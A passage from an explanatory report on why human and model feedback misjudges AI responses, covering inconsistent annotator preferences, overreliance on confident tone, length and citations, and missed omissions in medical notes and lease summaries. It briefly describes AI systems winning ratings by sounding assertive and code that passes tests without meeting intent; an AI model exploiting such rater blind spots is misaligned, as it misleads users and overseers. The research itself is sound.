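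In PRISM, a data set in which people scored model responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person probably had no real preference. One annotator had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

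They attributed another 14 cases to annotators constructing preferences on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. Four more cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

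All 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, so the breakdown can't show how common non-attitudes or constructed preferences are. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. The researchers acknowledge both limits.

Ghafouri and colleagues' second source, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request is. They compared ratings that the same annotators gave to differently worded versions of what they considered the same request. In 71% of 281 comparisons, the ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

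This evidence comes from only three pairs of requests, which a single researcher judged equivalent. For the reactor pair, the average ratings also differed by 15 points. Either the two requests weren't quite equivalent, or one wording sounded more alarming to many people, which would be a systematic error.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of the 13-point difference. The study's measure of inconsistency starts from how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme, and someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

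Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They accept that an unstable preference can still be useful when annotators are weighing conflicting but legitimate considerations. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time, for example, has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. The exception is when the choice depends on wording or presentation order, because a reward model would then learn to reward those features.

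They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. This should help with instructions that have definite requirements, since whether a lease summary lists every fee is a matter of fact. But to choose between two summaries, an annotator may also have to weigh a missing fee against a clearer layout, and even a careful annotator could weigh them differently on another day.

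## Factual errors and the effect of an assertive tone

Annotators must notice that a claim is false before they can weigh it against a response's clear layout. Noticing the error usually takes evidence from outside the response, and confident wording may discourage people from looking for it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested both ideas in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using responses from models of that year. Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are only of historical interest, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 have again studied how people react to confident text.

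### What an overall score leaves out

The researchers collected three kinds of prompt: news articles to summarise, Amazon product specifications to turn into sales descriptions, and "how to" questions from WikiHow. Four language models responded, and existing human-written answers made up a fifth set, giving 900 responses in total. Annotators from Prolific judged them two at a time.

Some annotators checked responses for ten types of error, answering yes or no for each: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to human opinions or abilities, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevant material, factual errors, inconsistency with the request (such as a summary that changes a figure from the article), and self-contradiction. Other annotators, who never saw this list, scored the same responses from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

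To estimate how much each error cost a response, Hosking and colleagues fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors:

score = b − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

Each x is 1 if annotators marked that error and 0 if they didn't, so each weight w is the number of points deducted for that error. The method also penalizes large weights, which reduces the weight of an uninformative error type to zero. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

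The penalty may explain why the four rarest error types got no weight. In the method's usual form, and if errors occur independently, the penalty setting used here, 0.01, lowers each weight by about 0.01 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses with the error. For an error in 1% of responses, that is about one point on the five-point scale. Harmful content could therefore matter a great deal to people and still get no weight. But the penalty doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors. Annotators marked factual errors in about 6% of responses and refusals in about 2%, so the penalty lowered the weight of refusals more.

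People may not have noticed the false claims, or they may have noticed them and cared little. The regression can't separate these explanations, but annotators clearly found factual errors hard to judge. On 200 pairs that several people annotated, chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1) ranged from 0.94 for refusal down to 0.64 for factual errors. Annotators can see a refusal on the screen, but they have to search to check a fact.

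As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the mismatched response lower in more than 97% of cases, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which annotators form a general impression of a response and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

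Passing an attention check shows that annotators are paying attention, but not that they are verifying facts. Even attention is hard to get when the input is long. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check that the researchers had designed to be simple and visible, even though they had screened participants, run several pilots, offered a bonus for passing and spent almost £800.

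### Errors in confident responses

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models an extra instruction that annotators couldn't see. One version told the model to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for very simple or very complex language, and a baseline had no extra instruction. They also replaced the human-written answers with responses from Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF. The experiment produced 1,500 responses.

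Separate groups of annotators marked errors, scored overall quality, and rated how assertive and complex each response was. The authors checked 300 responses for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of responses in which annotators and authors each found an error. It excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% at baseline to 24% under the cautious instruction.

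| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: annotators | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: annotators | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Annotators undercounted factual errors in every condition, and the gap was widest for authoritative responses. Even if every response they marked did contain a factual error, they caught only 57% of the faulty responses in the cautious condition, 21% at baseline and 9% in the authoritative condition. The false positive rate, meaning the share of faulty responses they accepted, was therefore at least 43%, 79% and 91% respectively. Some of their marks were probably mistaken, which would make the true rates higher.

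Tone had no significant effect on judgments of formatting or relevance, which annotators can check against the prompt. Annotators marked irrelevant material in 14.6% of cautious responses and 3.9% of authoritative ones, but the authors' figures fell similarly, from 14.6% to 5.3%. Complex language didn't significantly change how many factual errors annotators marked.

Repetition doesn't fit this pattern. Annotators can see it in the response itself, yet they marked it in only 1.2% of authoritative responses, while the authors found it in 10.5%. A lack of outside evidence can't explain that gap. People may search less carefully for any fault when a response sounds authoritative.

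The study's instructions asked annotators to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the annotators had little time or incentive to do so. They were paid 60p for each pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article, read both responses and answer every question about each, so few can have looked up more than one or two claims.

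The evidence on tone is weaker than the evidence that annotators miss errors. Judging from the percentages, the authors checked only 48 to 59 responses in each row of the table. The gap between annotators and authors on factual errors is about 17 percentage points wider in the authoritative condition than in the cautious one, but a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 2 to 32 points. The authoritative gap is only 6 points wider than the baseline gap, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hedging makes annotators suspicious than that extra confidence reassures them.

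The authors were also testing their own hypothesis and could see the tone of each response. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

The instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in the cautious condition said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. In the authoritative condition, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the authors found fewer factual errors in the cautious responses than in the authoritative ones, while annotators marked more errors in the cautious ones. The difference in content is unlikely to explain why the two counts differed in opposite directions.

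### The same claims in a different tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Critical or Compliant?*, keeping the claims fixed and changing only the wording. Each of 800 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk read one social scenario with a picture, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The researchers had planted an error, such as a contradiction or an invented detail, in most of the reasoning passages, and they assigned the tone at random. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one used "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one used "definitely" and "it is evident that".

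Confident wording reduced participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Participants caught invented details 66% of the time on average. If that were the rate with neutral wording, confident wording would reduce it to about 54%.

In this experiment, confident wording made participants less likely to notice errors, but it did not significantly change how far they agreed with the verdict or whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. One possible reason is that people already have views on moral questions, so a model's tone sways them less. These null results matter because annotators also make an overall judgment in preference comparisons.

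Participants also reported errors in 15.5% of the reasoning that contained none. The researchers estimated one effect of tone for sound and flawed reasoning combined, so an assertive tone may have made people less willing to report any error, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Either change would lead annotators to approve flawed reasoning more often during training.

Tone has a clearer effect on belief when people have little knowledge of their own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. The model's explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each increase in stated confidence raised people's estimates for all three models tested. Most participants had no independent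 way to judge the answers. On the exam questions with GPT-3.5, they could use the model's answer to choose their own, and they were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model.

Numerical statements of confidence seem to have a similar effect. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,300 people, in which some saw a model's answer and others saw the answer with the model's stated confidence. The accuracy of their own answers rose by 6 percentage points without the stated confidence and 7.5 with it. Their confidence in those answers rose by 11 points without it and 16 with it, so most of the extra confidence was not matched by greater accuracy.

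### Assertiveness and the overall verdict

For training, the most important question is whether tone changes the overall quality score. Hosking and colleagues found that these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness ratings and 0.53 with complexity ratings. If the relationship with assertiveness were entirely causal, assertiveness would account for about 46% of the variation in quality scores (the square of the correlation).

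There are good reasons to think the effect is smaller. A model may write more assertively when it has a good answer, and people may describe an answer as assertive because they think it is good. The wording of the question makes the second more likely, because annotators rated assertiveness under the heading "Persuasiveness" and were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. Good answers tend to persuade people, so the ratings would be correlated even if tone had no effect.

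The scores for each instruction are more informative, because the researchers controlled the instruction. Authoritative responses scored only slightly higher than the baseline, while cautious ones scored worst. This again looks more like a penalty for hedging than a reward for confidence, and hedged answers such as the one about ordinary gin deserved lower scores.

Hosking and colleagues also compared models to see whether RLHF might increase assertiveness. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the other models, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded least assertive. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness by more than its quality. But Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores, using a different method. The two models also differed in size, developer and training data, so the comparison can't isolate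 the effect of RLHF. It does show that a model can get good ratings without sounding especially assertive.

Newer votes show the same association. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI model decide which of two responses showed more of a given trait, then compared its choices with people's votes on Arena. Their measure, called strength, multiplies Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, by the share of pairs in which the trait and the vote both point to one response. Because the order of responses is random, it reduces to:

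strength = (pairs where the vote favours the trait − pairs where it goes against the trait) / all pairs

Making more confident statements had a strength of 0.10, meaning that the more confident response won more votes than the less confident one by a margin of 10% of all pairs. Being more factually correct had a strength of 0.11. Structured formatting (0.17) and greater length (0.16) had higher strengths, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a negative one (−0.05).

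These correlations don't show that voters value confidence as much as truth, because strong models may write responses that are both confident and correct. The labels for factual correctness also came from an AI model, which could have rated confident responses as more accurate than they were. Even so, a reward model fitted to such votes could score confident wording highly.

### When tone is a reasonable guide

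Readers can judge whether a claim is true by its tone as soon as they read it, while looking it up can take several minutes. Judging by tone often works among people, because speakers lose credibility when they are caught bluffing and so have a reason to sound sure only when they are sure.

A confident tone is evidence that a claim is true if true claims are more likely than false ones to be stated confidently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured this by prompting three models from 2024 to express certainty or doubt while answering multiple-choice questions. About 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were wrong, compared with about 19% of its English answers overall. By Bayes' rule, strong wording should roughly double the odds that an answer is right, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true would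 rise to about 65%. That is useful, but an annotator would learn far more by checking the claim against a source.

For two Llama 3.1 models, accuracy was about the same whether the wording was strong or weak. Across five languages, 39% of the larger model's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of the smaller model's. Trusting these models' strongly worded answers more would not help someone judge which answers were correct. An annotator usually doesn't know which model wrote a response, so they can't tell how well its tone predicts its accuracy.

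Rathi and colleagues also asked bilingual speakers whether they would rely on the start of a model's answer to a hard trivia question or look the answer up. In all five languages, people relied on strongly worded answers often enough to risk accepting many wrong ones. The researchers note that people rely even more on plain statements with no expression of certainty. This fits the results of Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where hedging lowered scores much more than extra confidence raised them.

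A hedge is useful if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people's estimates of whether an answer was right separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved and the gap narrowed. This last result comes from a reanalysis of existing ratings, not a new experiment with matched wording.

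*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested two ways of placing hedges in an AI partner's turns. When researchers hedged exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When hedges were based on the system's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and no change in acceptance was statistically significant. Acceptance of wrong turns still fell by 16 percentage points, so the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. People seem to use hedges sensibly, and the harder task is getting a system to hedge in the right places.

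Some evidence suggests that the tone of recent systems can indicate whether an answer is accurate, even without special hedging. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) perceived genuine answers as more confident than hallucinated (made-up) ones. But the same halo effect could have influenced this result, since participants who found an answer believable may have remembered it as confident.

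### Length and citations

Length and citations also give readers an impression of reliability with little effort on their part. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations as well as their wording. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the briefest, which gave no reasoning, about 9. People judged answers with longer explanations more likely to be correct, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored 0.54 on the measure of discrimination with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

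A longer response can be better for other reasons, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. Findeis and colleagues found in other data that experts favoured longer responses slightly less than other annotators did, with strengths of 0.30 and 0.32 compared with 0.37.

Citations should help annotators by showing them where to look for evidence, but only if they open the sources. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who had asked a question and compared the answers of two models that could search the web. They added features such as length and the number of citations to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, and found that longer responses and those with more citations tended to win.

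For about 800 conversations, an automated system also compared each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Users apparently gave a response about as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones, since the coefficients for the number of each were 0.27 and 0.29. With everything else equal, a lead of one unit in either number, on the study's normalised scale, would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

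These results are also correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. A thorough response may win on its content and happen to contain more citations of every kind. The "irrelevant" group also included claims that differed only subtly from the source, and some users might have accepted those claims after reading the source. Still, if people had routinely checked the sources, responses with citations that contradicted their claims should have lost some votes.

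Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature seem more careful. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its users preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. The coefficient for length was also smaller, at 0.14 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, controlling for which model had written each response. They found that annotators preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations reduced a response's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The effect of length was no longer significant, perhaps because some models write responses that are both longer and better.

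In a second data set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that annotators with PhD-level expertise penalized citations that didn't match the reference list. An annotator can spot that fault without opening a source, so the penalty is little evidence of whether they checked the claims. But annotators in both data sets had access to the cited sources, and expertise probably made those sources easier to use. The preference for more citations in Search Arena may therefore depend on who is judging and how much they care about the references.

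### Specialists miss errors too

Expertise doesn't solve the problem when claims take a long time to check. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists judged claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published on the topics they covered, proposed the research questions, and chosen the three reports they felt most confident about. They also knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

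The hidden tests were claims with known answers, and the researchers had planted an error in four out of five. Some cited the wrong source, some reversed cause and effect, and others claimed more than the evidence supported. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly.

That figure gives a range for the false positive rate, if each claim counted simply as supported or unsupported. The specialists accepted between 24% of the planted errors, if they recognised none of the supported claims, and 49%, if they recognised all of them. The true rate is probably near the upper end, because the supported claims were narrow and easy to trace to a source. This is much better than the crowdworkers' record in Hosking and colleagues' study, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

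Automatic checkers also have trouble with these claims. SAFE, a 2024 system by Wei and colleagues that checks facts by searching the web, was 27.5 percentage points less accurate on them than the newer agent that Huang and colleagues built.

The specialists did far better when they no longer had to find all the evidence themselves. In later rounds, AI agents challenged existing verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again, but much of the original difficulty seems to have been finding the evidence rather than understanding it.

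## Omitted requirements

Noticing that a response left something out is harder than checking a claim in a report, because an omission gives the specialist no statement to start from.

### What counts as an omission

An omission is a requirement in the instruction that the response leaves out without saying so. The tenant asked for every deadline in her lease, and the response listed four of the five and didn't mention the check-out inspection. The subletting mistake in the same response isn't an omission, because the sentence about subletting contradicts the lease.

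If the response had included a note that it didn't cover the annex, the tenant's request would still be unmet, but she would know where to look for the rest. The same is true of an open refusal. Leaving something out can also be the right choice. For example, a lease may include the landlord's bank details, but a summary of under 200 words is better without them if the tenant didn't ask for them.

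An annotator can easily tell what is missing when a request asks for "every deadline", but has to decide which facts were needed when it asks only for a summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, encountered this problem with AI systems that draft medical notes from recorded consultations. They used language models to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. The researchers point out that a concise note can legitimately leave facts out, so many of these omissions may reflect good judgment.

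Judgments about which details matter also vary. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details, agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.18. Kappa reached 0.66 in a later run with a written grading scale, but the models and the details had also changed.

Partial mentions are hard to classify too. In one example from *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), a patient reported dizziness and light-headedness, but the summary mentioned only light-headedness. Two annotators said the summary didn't include the fact, and one said it partially did. The four annotators for *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) had a detailed handbook, but it had to be revised after the first 15 summaries, mainly to clarify what counted as an omission.

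Comparing a response with a reference answer isn't enough to show that the system omitted a requirement, because the reference answer may contain facts that the source lacks. According to *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023), summaries by models of that time often left out a clinician's follow-up actions, such as informing a colleague of the findings. The human-written summaries mentioned these actions, but the source reports probably didn't, so the models had no way to include them.

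### Why a gap is harder to find than a mistake

An annotator can trace the subletting sentence to a clause, but to notice that the inspection deadline is missing, they must first find it in the annex, which the model failed to do.

This makes it more likely that the annotator and the model will miss the same thing. Suppose annotators who skim the lease find each of the four deadlines in the main text 95% of the time, but the one in the annex only 50% of the time. On average, they find 86% of the deadlines. But if the model omits only the annex deadline, half of the annotators will approve its incomplete list. Their average success rate is a poor guide to the false positive rate because the model tends to omit the deadlines that annotators are also most likely to miss.

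An annotator who can't find support for a sentence may mark it as wrong, but one who gives up searching for an omission has no reason to be suspicious. In *Real-World Summarization*, crowdworkers marked errors in short highlights drawn from longer descriptions. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find the information in the description assumed it wasn't there.

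Psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for people's insensitivity to missing information. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a chart of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Some people saw a chart with major causes removed. They should have raised their estimate for the remaining category, "all other problems", by enough to cover the missing causes, but they raised it far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. They knew the missing causes but didn't think of them when the chart looked complete.

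Later research on consumers found that people often judge a product confidently from an incomplete description. They become more cautious when something draws attention to the gap, such as a rival product whose description includes the missing feature. These findings suggest that an annotator who sees a tidy list of four deadlines could be less likely to wonder whether a fifth is missing, although the experiments didn't involve model responses.

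Omissions are much easier to find when someone has already listed what should be there. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024), models turned structured data into sentences, so the researchers knew every item that each text should mention. A program could look for omissions in all 71,644 texts, and three students then checked 12,886 of them, marking each item as mentioned, omitted or distorted. An instruction with seven numbered requirements gives the annotator a similar list, but a request to include every deadline in a 28-page lease does not. Some proposed remedies therefore have people or models write the list first.

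### How many omissions people catch

Most direct measurements come from medicine. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures and found that people caught from about 25% to 92% of omissions, depending on the task and on whether they could see the source.

In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed summaries that Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, had written of hospital records and doctor-patient conversations. They highlighted important content in the source that the summary had left out. In 38 reviews without assistance, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took about 11 minutes per review. In the other 37, they used software that pointed out likely omissions.

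The clinicians worked under better conditions than most annotators do. They knew the subject, had the source and were explicitly looking for missing content. The sources were also fairly short, averaging 52 sentences for the conversations and 115 for the hospital records. A paid annotator with five minutes to compare two responses would probably find fewer omissions.

The 50.4% figure depends on which sentences GPT-5 counted as omissions. GPT-5 labelled each sentence in the source as important or not, and as covered by the summary or not. Two clinicians also went through a sample of documents sentence by sentence, and their labels were used to check GPT-5's. GPT-5 and the clinicians agreed on which sentences were omissions with an F1 score of 0.66 on conversations and 0.80 on hospital records, where 1 means perfect agreement. The clinicians scored 0.72 and 0.85 against each other.

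Even a very thorough reviewer would therefore be unlikely to find all of GPT-5's omissions. If the realistic maximum is between 66% and 80%, the clinicians found roughly 63% to 76% of what they could have found. This correction is rough, because F1 also penalises sentences wrongly marked as omissions, but it suggests that some of the shortfall came from disagreement about what was important.

Physicians did worse in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues summarise. The researchers planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients, and reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of objective errors.

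That result counts against the idea that people find omissions especially hard to notice. But the physicians reviewed the drafts without the source document, so they couldn't check false statements against it. They may have had to rely on their own knowledge to recognise either kind of mistake, which would remove much of what usually makes false statements easier to catch. A better test would give people the source and plant both kinds of mistake in the same texts.

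The highest detection rates for omissions come from radiology. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a 2026 study, planted five types of errors in reports and compared how well radiologists of different seniority and language models found them. Fox and colleagues report that the study's twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions, with an average of 61.8%. These omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself, such as a measurement without its number. The missing inspection deadline is harder to notice because the lease summary reads well without it.

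In another radiology experiment, Gertz and colleagues also planted omissions, along with insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80%. The review doesn't give a separate figure for omissions, and the spelling mistakes may have raised these rates.

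Clinicians can be effective reviewers. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Unlike an annotator reading a stranger's lease, a clinician who took part in the consultation may remember what the note should contain.

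Evidence from translation is mostly about how to record omissions. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a widely used scheme for marking translation errors, has annotators mark an omission in the source text, since the translation has no words to mark. Annotators therefore have to read both texts. But the number of omissions they mark doesn't show how many they overlook, so a low count could mean either that the translation is complete or that the check was careless.

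### Two error counts from the same notes

When people and an automated reviewer disagree, the one that finds more errors is not necessarily right. Bergman and colleagues (2026) compared notes written by clinicians and by an AI system in a simulation covering five countries. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Everyone on Bergman's team worked for the company whose system they were evaluating, and they published both figures.

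The automated reviewer may have caught many errors that the clinicians missed, but it could also have raised many false alarms. Suppose the clinicians were right about 1,000 notes, so 62 contained errors and 938 did not. An automated reviewer that caught all 62 would flag 244 notes in total if it also wrongly flagged 182 of the clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 19%. That rate is plausible, because when Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of using a model as a reviewer, two flagged about 32% of notes that the researchers had already checked and repaired.

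Changing the definition of an error can produce an equally large gap even when the notes don't change. Vachhani and colleagues (2026) ran one automated reviewer twice on the same 100 notes. The measured rate of unsupported content was 35.2% under one definition and 9.1% under another. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial note-writing products, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

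Asking more clinicians to decide who is right may not help much. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. To choose between 6.2% and 24.4%, researchers would need notes with a known set of errors. They would also need to count omissions separately, since both figures include all types of errors.

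Comparisons of omissions between studies also depend on whether they count errors or notes. In earlier audits of AI-written medical notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in *One note in three*. But the share of notes with an omission was similar, at 15.4% in *One note in three* and 18% in the one earlier study that counted this way. A note that leaves out ten small facts adds ten to a count of errors but only one to a count of incomplete notes.

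### What model reviewers miss

Tests on language models show a much clearer difference between detecting omissions and detecting visible mistakes. Fox and colleagues started with notes they had checked for completeness and made flawed versions by removing, adding or altering one fact. They measured how often a model scored the flawed note lower than the original, where guessing would give 50%. Across their eight designs, the models ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was missing one.

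In ordinary use, a reviewer has no complete note for comparison. When the researchers showed the models one note at a time, the best of the designs that scored notes from 0 to 10 flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Models did worst when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. Fox and colleagues found no human figures for this case.

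These models answered without extended reasoning. More reasoning helped but didn't close the gap. A model from a second developer didn't close it either, though it flagged about 20% of incomplete notes and only 2% of complete ones. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools and recommend a method they designed, but they released their test set and prompts so others could check the results.

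In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. They added a wrong answer to some keys and removed a correct one from others. Models reviewing the keys caught the wrong answers six to seven times as often as the omissions.

The models also flagged keys that contained no mistakes, so some of those catches were luck. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrong answers and 9 for omissions. The 95% interval for omissions ran from −1 to 20, so the models may not have been detecting omissions at all.

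Chen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a reviewer can look at a wrong answer and reject it, but has to think of a missing answer before noticing that it isn't there. In another experiment, they tested these abilities separately by showing models a list of 15 words and asking them either to judge whether individual words met a rule, such as containing a double letter, or to list all the words that did. The largest of the Qwen2.5 models, an open-weight family from 2024, scored 0.77 on the F1 scale when judging words and 0.48 when listing them. It was shown every word in both tasks, so it had more trouble producing a complete set than recognising what belonged in it.

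Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to almost zero. A reviewer with more resources may therefore miss far fewer omissions, at least when a simple rule defines what should be included. Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to work out from a written description what a piece of software should do.

These results don't measure human annotators, and models may have a weakness that people don't share. In *AbsenceBench*, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues, models were much worse at detecting omissions than insertions, even though they could see the original document beside the edited one and didn't have to work out what should be there. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to the way language models process text, in which a gap leaves nothing for the model to attend to. People don't read that way, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues'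 study showed no such difference.

The tests on models support the more general point that any reviewer, human or machine, needs a list of what should be there in order to check for completeness. This explains why completeness takes more work to check, but it isn't enough to predict how often an annotator will skip that work.

### When there are two responses to compare

There is almost no direct evidence about omissions in preference comparisons. The human studies above measured clinicians reviewing one text at a time, not paid annotators choosing between two responses. Neither Hosking and colleagues' ten error types nor the categories in *Real-World Summarization* included missing content, so an annotator in either study who noticed a missing deadline had no obvious place to record it.

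A second response could help annotators catch omissions. If one lease summary includes the inspection deadline and the other doesn't, an annotator who reads both carefully may notice the difference without going through the lease. They would still need to open the annex to find out whether the first summary invented the deadline. Many annotators also don't finish reading the response they reject, so they may never reach the extra item.

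The second response helps least with omissions the model makes often. Suppose a model leaves the inspection deadline out of 10% of its summaries, independently each time. Both summaries would omit it in only 1% of pairs and exactly one would in 18%, so an annotator who saw an incomplete summary would usually have a complete one to compare it with. If the model leaves the deadline out 80% of the time, both summaries omit it in 64% of pairs. In those pairs, the annotator can discover the omission only by reading the annex.

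## Intent and procedure that the response does not show

An annotator who reads the lease and its annex can find the missing inspection deadline, but cannot learn from either document why the tenant wants the summary or how the model produced it.

### What the tenant meant

The tenant wants to know whether she can leave in March. A response that accurately explains how break clauses work but doesn't answer that question would not meet her intent, whether or not an annotator notices.

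Her question is also slightly ambiguous. She could be asking whether the lease can end in March, or whether she can move out then and keep paying rent until it ends. The annex rules out ending the lease but may not stop her moving out. An answer to either question fits her words, and a careful response would make clear which one it is answering. An annotator could fairly mark a response down for leaving this unclear, but not for choosing the meaning she didn't intend.

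An annotator may also prefer a table to a paragraph. If the tenant would be equally happy with either, that preference is the annotator's own taste.

A preference comparison records only which response the annotator preferred, so these differences disappear. An annotator who can't ask the tenant what she wanted has to guess, as some of Multi-SFT's annotators did when an instruction mentioned "the actress" without naming her. Annotators who guess can still have high agreement. If seven in ten tenants who ask this question want to end the lease, and every annotator assumes that all of them do, the annotators will agree with one another but misread three requests in ten.

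Having requesters and strangers judge the same responses is a direct way to measure how much accuracy is lost when strangers guess what the requester wanted. Reviews of AI-written code offer a less direct comparison, between the results of automatic tests and the judgments of people who know what the code is for.

### Code that passes its tests

Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts, and they have to deal with the consequences. They know much more about a project's needs than its tests can cover, although they often didn't report the problem a change is meant to fix.

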